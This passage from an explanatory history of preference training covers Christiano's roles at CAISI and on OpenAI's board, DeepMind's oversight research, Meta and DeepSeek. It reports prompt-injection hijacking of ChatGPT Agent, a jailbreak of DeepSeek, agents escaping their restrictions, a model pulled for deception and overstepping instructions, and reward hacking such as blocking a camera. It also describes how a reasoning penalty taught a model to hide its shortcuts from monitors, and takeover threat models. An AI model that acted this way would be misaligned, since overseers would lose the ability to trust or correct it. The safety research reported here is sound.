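The work continued in 2025, when CAISI's testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They combined these with an attack that feeds the agent hostile instructions, and could take control of its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests,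 compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Christiano stayed through the change of government and was a senior technical adviser by September 2026. It is hard to say how much of the institute's work was his. Kelly had been the institute's head, although Patel introduced Christiano as its former head in November 2026. The institutes published the evaluations as their own work and didn't credit him with particular tests.

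The idea of testing models before release would probably have reached the US government without Christiano. Britain's institute was already doing it, and in June 2024 it tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the Americans. Christiano knew how the companies trained their models and had set up a project that tested them from outside, which was experience few officials had. He probably improved the tests, but his experience is weak evidence that the agreements depended on him.

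### A seat on the foundation's board

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, announced Christiano's appointment to its board of directors on September 9, 2026. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business.

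Christiano has a vote on the OpenAI foundation's board, but he is only an observer on the company's board, where he can follow discussions but not vote. Some outlets, including Axios in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, wrongly reported that he had a seat on both. His vote on the foundation's board still matters to the company because that board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Trust he sat on at Anthropic until 2024 has a similar power over part of Anthropic's board.

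When Christiano joined, nine people sat on the boards of both the OpenAI foundation and the company. Only he and Kolter sat on the foundation's board alone, so they were the only two directors who oversaw the company without also helping to run it.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. The agreement required that, within a year, at least one "current" foundation director besides the committee's chair serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined about seven weeks before that deadline. His appointment doesn't strictly meet the condition if "current" meant someone who was already a director in 2025, but it does on a looser reading. Under either reading, OpenAI could have chosen someone with no background in alignment.

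Christiano kept his post as an adviser at CAISI, where he recuses himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. Financial News described a narrower recusal, covering only work related to OpenAI.

### The power to halt a release

On paper, the committee has stronger powers than most company safety teams. Under the agreement with California, it can demand measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when a model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security.

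When the committee or the company's board deals with safety and security issues, it may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not investors' profits. This is stricter than the balancing required of Anthropic's directors, but it applies only to those issues, and people may disagree about whether a decision, such as how quickly to build a data centre, is one of them.

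One observer pointed out that a power over releases would not address most of the danger, because a model can do serious harm while the company is training it or using it internally. Under the agreement, the committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", so its approval right arguably covers training too. But halting a release is the only drastic measure specified in the agreement, so the committee might have to argue for its right to stop a training run.

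The committee also needs to know what is happening inside the company. Its chair can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The foundation can ask for free access to the company's staff, research and models. If the foundation and the company disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides, but all but two of its members are also directors of the company.

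California can take a dispute over these terms to court in San Francisco. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, though that provision doesn't give the attorney general a veto.

There is little public evidence that the committee has used its power. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) carries, in Ukrainian, a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final word on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, which had come out the week before. The report adds that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on several recent cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems.

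The best candidate is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task.

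OpenAI's public explanation came from its own safety staff, and neither account credits the committee. The committee may have approved the decision, or the company may have acted first and left it nothing to veto. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) treats the decision as the company's own and argues that no private company should be making it.

In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they had worked within the company's norms and that their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. They also say that Balesni had discussed his work on shared industry commitments with board members and senior executives.

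Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also asked the company not to build models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. A right to halt releases is of limited use for these requests, which concern staff, auditors and the design of future models. They appealed to the committee because it has wider responsibility for OpenAI's safety practices.

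### Christiano's reasons and estimates

Christiano wrote in his September 9 statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they could verify.

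He gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. One was that AI may soon do all AI research. OpenAI had predicted this might be possible within 18 months, and he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Those AI systems would then build better ones. If the feedback is strong enough, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than there has been since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

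His other reason was that an agent trained with reinforcement learning might learn to pursue goals that usually go along with reward, and then hide what it is doing and resist human control to achieve them. Christiano had long considered this possible in theory, and he thought recent incidents at AI companies showed that it was no longer only theoretical.

Newspapers have quoted many different probabilities from him. They measure different things, and some depend on what developers do.

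| Date | What might happen | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Doom" soon after human-level AI | None stated | 50% |
| 2023 | AI takeover in which many or most people die | None stated | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | None; he allowed for whatever developers and governments might do | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | The same | 15% |
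| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | Development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | None stated | "More like" 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |

In an April 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that people would irreversibly damage their future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He explained that the larger figure also covers disasters in which AI doesn't take over. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) gave both figures without explaining the difference.

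The November figures come from the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto on three consecutive nights, and from an interview with Patel published a few days later. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Wells's subtitle, that AI will "probably kill most of us", goes further. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) correctly reports the three-year figure as conditional on AI companies taking no proactive steps.

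It would be wrong to conclude that his three-year estimate rose from 15% to 50% in two months, since the second figure assumes the fastest possible development. But the two are hard to reconcile unless it rose somewhat. Suppose $p$ is the chance that development continues at full speed, and $q$ is the three-year risk if it doesn't. Then

$$15\% = 50\% \times p + q \times (1 - p)$$

Even if slower development carried no risk ($q = 0$), $p$ could only be 30%, and with $q$ at 10% it would be 12.5%. In September Christiano would therefore have had to think that a slowdown was very likely. In Toronto he described the risk as "exceptionally high" even if governments did slow development, which makes $q$ larger and $p$ smaller still, so he had probably become more worried.

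Someone who still believed the one-year figure of 4% he gave in September could have said that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited new evidence: hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, as well as METR's work. In September he had said that his numbers expressed how big he thought the problem was and didn't come from a precise model.

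### The call to stop improving algorithms

In November Christiano argued that AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security. He assumes they will have to slow down at some point, because a very fast increase in AI's abilities would probably leave people unable to control it. If an adversary such as China can steal the models or the methods behind them, it can race ahead when the companies slow down. The American government would then have to choose between continuing with something it considers dangerous and letting another country do it.

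He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. He estimated that fixing this would take at least several months, and possibly six to twelve.

In Toronto he made the same argument about the ability to slow down. Developers might have only a few months between AI with moderate effects and superhuman AI. Models can also recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a test may not reveal the danger. An AI system resisting control could make it harder for a government to act by recruiting human allies and creating confusion about who was responsible. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as wanting to slow down "until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down later". In practice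 this meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models".

Christiano acknowledged that the proposal has a drawback, since companies fear that someone else will go ahead if they stop, and that few people share his view. But he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. Stronger security wouldn't solve alignment. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thought no current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

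Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of this in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* and says that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described the same world in 2016.

### The exit agreement

After the board appointment, a critic asked Christiano whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. He replied that he had signed the standard one and had never said so publicly.

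The journalist Kelsey Piper saw that agreement in May 2024. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, she wrote that it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI: Fallout*, adds that OpenAI gave people short deadlines and threatened to stop them from selling their equity. The documents also prohibited interference with the company's business relationships.

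OpenAI changed its policy within days of Piper's first report. Altman apologised, saying he hadn't known about the threat and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. His signature was on documents that gave OpenAI broad power over that equity, which made it harder to believe that he hadn't known. The company said it would remove the clause from its exit papers and leave vested equity alone. It also began contacting former employees to release them from the standard agreement.

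By then Christiano had been at NIST for about five weeks. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published at the end of May 2024, named him among several officials and researchers and asked them to say publicly if they were not bound by a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. It argued that people can hardly evaluate or regulate AI while legally bound not to criticize a leading developer. Christiano didn't answer at the time.

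The dates reduce the apparent conflict. The institute signed its agreement with OpenAI in August 2024 and tested o1 after that. If OpenAI's release covered Christiano, as it should have for anyone with the standard agreement, he was free to criticise the company by the time his institute tested its models. He also says he had no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and has none now, so OpenAI couldn't have taken shares from him during those five weeks, though it could still have sued him.

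His silence afterwards is harder to defend. Until May 2024 the agreement forbade him to mention it. From then until September 2026 he was apparently free to, and people relying on his judgement of OpenAI would have wanted to know. Officials who test companies have a good reason to avoid commenting on them, though disclosing an old agreement isn't the same as criticising anyone. In 2026 Christiano explained in detail how this had happened, and disputed his critics' reading of what the agreement meant in law and in practice. One person who had raised the matter as a reason to doubt him found the explanation pretty reasonable.

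### Whether he can stay independent

Some of the strongest criticism of Christiano's move to OpenAI's board came from people in AI safety. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that such affiliations had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with less integrity. In this critic's view, AI companies have captured much of the field, which can recover only if people are willing to describe the companies honestly, and a director has committed himself not to do that. The critic resigned from Constellation, a research centre whose strategy Christiano has strongly influenced.

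Others thought a field needs some people inside powerful institutions and others who remain free to speak. Christiano had largely stopped debating publicly when he entered the government, so on this view he had little public voice left to lose. A reader who missed his posts asked why anyone should have to choose between working inside and speaking freely. Another reader considered technical work at OpenAI unethical because the company would use it to advance capabilities, but thought an oversight role was defensible. That reader trusted him to resign and explain why if the committee proved powerless.

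The foundation cited Christiano's independence as a reason for appointing him. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, stressed Christiano's technical judgement and government experience. The committee probably needs someone who can tell whether a model's test results are reassuring, and few people have worked on that problem for as long as he has.

Christiano's public statements since then are some evidence against the prediction that he would go quiet. He acknowledged that being a director had softened his September statement, yet it was bleaker than most of what he had written before. In November he asked OpenAI to stop work that is central to its business and pointed to a security failure there. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, and he didn't reveal what the rest of the board thought. A director can give general warnings about the industry much more easily than he can report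 what he has learned about a particular model, which is what outsiders would most need from him.

The move also has drawbacks for the government. Financial News reports concern that AI companies are hiring officials to influence regulation. Its other examples include Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff who became an Anthropic director that February. CAISI doesn't regulate anyone, but it depends on a small number of people who know how to test frontier models. Because of his recusal, Christiano can no longer do that work there, even for models from OpenAI's competitors.

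## DeepMind, where Shane Legg stayed, and companies that hired none of the six

Shane Legg has worked at DeepMind since he co-founded it in 2010, and Google still trains its models partly on human preferences. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted the method without employing any of the 2017 authors. Those two companies give some idea of how much an organisation could do with the published work alone. DeepMind is a less clear comparison because it kept two of the authors, Legg and Miljan Martic, and also hired Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on preferences and language.

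### Shane Legg

Legg was DeepMind's chief scientist from its founding. He became Chief AGI Scientist after Google merged the company with Google Brain in April 2023, according to TIME. He used to ask job applicants how they felt about the arrival of AGI and its risks. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said talking to him had made her worry about her children's future.

Legg also leads the company's AGI Safety Council. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three others, describes the council as analysing the risks of AGI and recommending safety measures. The post mentions recommendations and advice to research and product teams, but it doesn't mention a power to stop releases, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has on paper.

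In September 2026 Legg took on a more public role as a director and managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. The other directors are Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and James Manyika, a Google president. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute's essays aren't meant as Google's official view. Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than the controls on it. He called Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models "worth considering", a friendly response that doesn't commit Google to anything.

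Legg co-wrote the 2017 paper, its Atari sequel and the 2018 agenda on reward modelling. DeepMind continued this work after Leike left. In January 2022 Matthew Rahtz and colleagues, including Legg and Leike, published *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Contractors judged hypothetical behaviour generated by a model, so that an agent could learn what was unsafe without doing it. When collecting objects in a simulated 3D world, the agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained in the standard way.

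### Miljan Martic

Martic's career has to be pieced together from author lists. In late 2017 he, Leike, Legg and five others at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small games that test whether agents behave safely. In several of them, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Two standard learning agents earned the reward but did badly on the hidden score.

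In 2018 Martic co-wrote the reward-modelling agenda and worked with Victoria Krakovna on discouraging agents from doing irreversible damage while pursuing a goal. He was also the first author of a paper on splitting a neural network among several parties so that none of them could use it without the others. He then moved from human preferences to studying what trained agents have learned. One of his papers on this, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, places him at DeepMind in March 2021. It is unclear whether he stayed or what he has worked on since.

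### Sparrow

DeepMind applied RLHF to a general chatbot in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which appeared two months before ChatGPT. Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese are the first authors, and Irving is the last, the usual place for a project's senior researcher. Legg and Martic, the two 2017 authors who had stayed at DeepMind, are not listed. Irving, who had come from OpenAI, probably did more than either of them to bring the method to DeepMind's chatbots.

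The chatbot, Sparrow, started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. At Anthropic, crowdworkers had decided for themselves what counted as harmful. DeepMind wrote 23 rules instead, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human, and asked people about one rule at a time:

1. In some conversations, a person compared several possible replies and picked the best.
2. In others, the person received one rule and tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, then judged whether it had.
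3. The picks trained a preference model like the earlier ones. The judgements trained a rule model, which reads a conversation together with a rule and estimates the chance that Sparrow broke it.
4. Reinforcement learning trained Sparrow against both models.

Because the rule model takes the rule as text input, a single model can handle all 23 rules. Developers can also see which rule a bad reply broke, which they can't tell from an ordinary preference score.

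Sparrow could search the web, which made its factual claims easier to judge because raters saw the evidence beside the reply. Sparrow wrote a search query, a program sent it to Google and added shortened results to the conversation, and Sparrow then wrote its reply with those results available. OpenAI had done something similar with its web-searching model for the same reason.

When people asked factual questions, Sparrow gave a plausible answer supported by its evidence 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, and about three times as often with a version guided only by a prompt. But the training didn't remove bias. A model can favour stereotypes across thousands of replies without breaking a rule in any one of them, so people who judge one conversation at a time can't see the bias.

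DeepMind treated Sparrow as a research project and never released it to the public. In late 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI differed more in whether they chose to release a product than in technique.

Anthropic included some of Sparrow's rules in the principles it published for Claude in 2023, and it needed only the paper to do so. McAleese moved to OpenAI, where he led the 2024 work on finding bugs with written critiques.

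### Gemini

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. According to the models' technical report, Google trained them in much the same stages as InstructGPT. To make them less harmful, it also used a method loosely inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional AI, with versions of Google's own content policies as the principles.

Researchers at Google had already compared AI judges with human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues trained some summarisers on labels from a language model and others on labels from people, using the Reddit comparisons OpenAI had released in 2020. Raters preferred summaries from the models trained on AI labels to those from an ordinary fine-tuned model 71% of the time, and summaries from the models trained on human labels 73% of the time. Neither did better in a direct comparison. The experiment combined an idea from Anthropic with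 data from OpenAI, both of which were public.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* still lists human preference data among the material for the last phase of training, alongside new reinforcement-learning methods that use multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. Google's 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 family puts more weight on using other models as judges and on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. A company has less need of the 2017 method when a program can check the answer.

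### Amplified oversight

In April 2025 Legg and 29 colleagues, including Tom Everitt, who had also worked on the 2018 agenda, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page account of how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that come from many people and systems interacting, with nobody clearly at fault), and concentrates on the first two. Fortune (2025) noted that it gives human extinction as an example of severe harm but doesn't explain how AGI might cause it. The paper leaves it to society to decide what else counts as severe.

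Their main idea for training an aligned system is amplified oversight, DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. The aim is to judge an AI system's output as well as a person could if they understood all the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to think. Dragan and colleagues show why this is difficult using move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Even experts didn't see at first how good the move was. If people had trained AlphaGo by rewarding moves they liked, it would have learned not to play it.

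Several parts of the approach continue ideas from 2017 and 2018:

| 2017 paper or 2018 agenda | 2025 approach |
|---|---|
| People compare behaviours, and a reward model learns from their choices | Judgements of good and bad answers still provide the training signal |
| Agents trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones | AI systems criticise answers, including their own, for example in a debate |
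| Ask people about the clips on which the reward models disagree | Estimate the system's uncertainty and choose training cases that cover it |
| Block some dangerous actions outright | A second AI system monitors actions, and rejects or flags any it is unsure about |
| Use interpretability to establish trust in an agent | The same, with some systems designed to be easier to understand |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who couldn't have worked out the answer alone decides which has the better case. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they agree on it, the mistake comes later; if they don't, it comes earlier. Ten such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check.

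In the original experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them to support competing answers.

Arguments in words are harder to divide into clear parts. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find, so the honest debater can't win by pointing it out. DeepMind also got mixed results in 2024, when Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge stronger ones. Debate worked better than having a single adviser argue for an answer that might be wrong. It was also clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text the judge hadn't seen, but not consistently on other tasks.

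DeepMind has also developed MONA, a method in which an overseer scores each step by how good its consequences are likely to be, and the agent is never rewarded for what actually happens later. The agent therefore has no reason to learn a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. In one test, an agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box there. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and push in several more, but the MONA agent didn't. A MONA agent can't discover good plans the overseer hasn't thought of, though, such as another move 37.

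The biggest difference from the 2018 agenda is that the authors plan for the possibility that training produces a system with the wrong goals. They would use monitoring and ordinary computer security to limit the damage. The earlier agenda listed such dangers, but mostly as obstacles to getting the reward right.

### The penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so a monitor can read them. In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally undermined this monitoring in a training run by applying a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

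The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

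If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose about fourfold, from about 11 to 46 ($126 \times 0.364$), while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty had taught the model to say less about its shortcuts without reducing how many it took.

In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes the cause fairly clear. The evidence is still limited, because this was one small run that Google analysed afterwards, and it was not part of any model Google released.

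OpenAI had reported the same effect in March 2025, after deliberately penalising a model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy was already in place when the accident happened. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception.

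The failure resembles the grasping robot's in 2017, but OpenAI could give people a better view of the robot. A written chain of reasoning is already the better view of how a model works through a task, so once training has distorted it, there may be no easy replacement. Cheng adds that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to. On a benchmark built after its release, Gemini 3.1 Pro did this better than any current model.

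### Legg's forecast

On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The DeepMind Institute defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

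The forecast is a small change for Legg. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he repeated this in 2023. That view has since become common. His definitions have shifted, though, so his old and new forecasts aren't exactly comparable. In September he had told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

Google's evidence of acceleration is weaker than Anthropic's. Google found in its report on Gemini 4 Argon that AI was automating some parts of its AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole. A month later, METR concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

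### Meta

Meta described its training in detail in *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* (Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues, July 2023). The models were free to download, and the paper was the fullest public account of RLHF at a large company since Anthropic's in 2022.

Meta had people write a prompt, compare two replies from different versions of the model, and record how much better the chosen one was. It collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, about 22 times as many as OpenAI had used for Reddit summaries. It added about 1.5 million from public sources, including roughly 177,000 from OpenAI's summarisation project and 166,000 from Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. Meta therefore got both the method and some of the judgements that Christiano's and Amodei's teams had paid for.

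The 2017 formula gives the same weight to a narrow preference as to an overwhelming one. Meta changed the penalty to use the strength of each choice:

$$\text{penalty} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen reply, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $m$ is a margin that is larger when the person found the chosen reply much better. If the chosen reply scores 1 point higher and $m = 0$, the penalty is 0.31, as in the original method. With $m = 1$, the penalty rises to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

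Anthropic had trained one preference model on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Meta trained two reward models, because it found that a single model handled the conflict between the two aims poorly. It used the safety model's score when the prompt was risky or the reply looked unsafe, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. For most of the project, Meta also used a simpler training method, in which the chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt and then learned to imitate the one with the highest score. Only the last version added the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used.

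Other parts were familiar, including the penalty for straying and the weekly batches of fresh comparisons.

Raters compared the largest Llama 2 chatbot with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. They preferred Llama 2 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5%, and called a tie 31.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, where Llama 2 was probably weaker. Many of the researchers at first preferred to train on answers written by people, but they became convinced that comparisons were cheaper and worked better, because annotators could recognise good writing that they couldn't have produced.

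By 2024 Meta had replaced more of the procedure. For Llama 3 it used direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford had published the year before. They started from the reward with a penalty for straying that OpenAI had used in 2019. For the model $\pi$ that does best on it, the reward can be written in terms of the model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

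As before, $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when the 2017 formula compares two replies. Developers can then fit $\pi$ directly to people's choices, making chosen replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta found that this took less compute than OpenAI's algorithm and was better at following instructions, though it kept a reward model to select good answers for training. It also dropped the margin, whose benefit shrank as the data grew.

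Meta had money, computing power and experienced researchers, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have reproduced preference training from the papers. Thomas Scialom, who helped lead the work, had already published on training summarisers with reinforcement learning. In the summer of 2025, after many developers found Llama 4 disappointing, Meta offered enormous pay packages to recruit researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but hired none of the six. It had been able to reproduce the preference training of 2022 from publications, but evidently didn't think it could catch up that way in 2025.

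### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that publishes its models' weights, departed further from the method. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, with a technical report. It had first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, rewarding it only for things that simple rules could check, such as a correct final answer to a mathematical problem. This training raised the share of problems R1-Zero solved on a single attempt in a difficult American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers avoided neural reward models at this stage because they expected the model to exploit them, as had happened in games in the 2017 and 2018 experiments.

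The algorithm, which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024, is a cheaper version of the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI's algorithm needs an extra network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. DeepSeek's model writes a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

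If one of four answers scores 1 for being right and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.7$ and becomes more likely, while the wrong ones get about $-0.6$ each and become less likely.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on examples as well, and brought reward models back at the end for helpfulness and safety. The team described the labeling in a longer account in Nature that September. To get training data for the helpfulness model, they had DeepSeek's V3 model compare pairs of answers four times each, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. V3 took the place of the human judge, as an AI system had in Constitutional AI. The team used the reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that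 using them for more steps led to reward hacking.

DeepSeek judged helpfulness by the final answer alone but harmlessness by the whole response, including the reasoning. Google avoids this kind of pressure. Although a penalty for harmful content differs from one for admitting to a shortcut, it may also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek described moving further from fixed preferences by having a judging model score general tasks using separate criteria for each prompt.

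Few of DeepSeek's researchers could have learned the method at an American lab. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time in the United States, mostly at universities.

A company could also learn by querying a rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Some of the exchanges, it said, were designed to make Claude grade answers as a reward model would. If this is right, DeepSeek obtained some of Anthropic's judgement about good answers without having its data, hiring its staff or getting its consent. In the Nature paper, DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used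 in pretraining contained many answers written by AI.

### Learning by hiring

Sociologists and economists have long studied the knowledge that people carry between organisations but documents don't. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described how British laboratories tried to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built one, and who often didn't know which details mattered.

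Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, asked when hiring an engineer has this effect. They followed engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones, and counted how often the new employer's patents cited the old employer's. Knowledge was more likely to move under three conditions, which hold for some of the authors' moves but not others:

| Condition | Where it holds | Where it doesn't |
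|---|---|---|
| The new employer isn't set in its technical ways | Amodei and Brown at Anthropic; Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute | Leike at OpenAI, which already had a preference-training team |
| The newcomer's expertise is far from what the employer has | Christiano in government | Leike at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, which both used RLHF before he came |
| The newcomer works outside the employer's core technology | Leike on supervising future models | Brown on large training runs, Leike on InstructGPT |

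Amodei and Brown are awkward examples of people bringing knowledge to a new employer, because they founded theirs, and all its initial knowledge came from its founders and early staff. Christiano's government job is the best example, because NIST had little experience with frontier models.

Later researchers are more cautious about how far the knowledge spreads. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal, 2011) compared citations to inventors' earlier patents before and after they changed jobs, using similar patents as a control. The new employer's use of those inventions rose by about 219%, but almost half of the increase was recruits building on their own ideas, and that share shrank surprisingly little over time. Leike's record looks similar. Recursive reward modelling and the automated researcher were most prominent in the teams he led, and OpenAI's programme broke up when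 he left.

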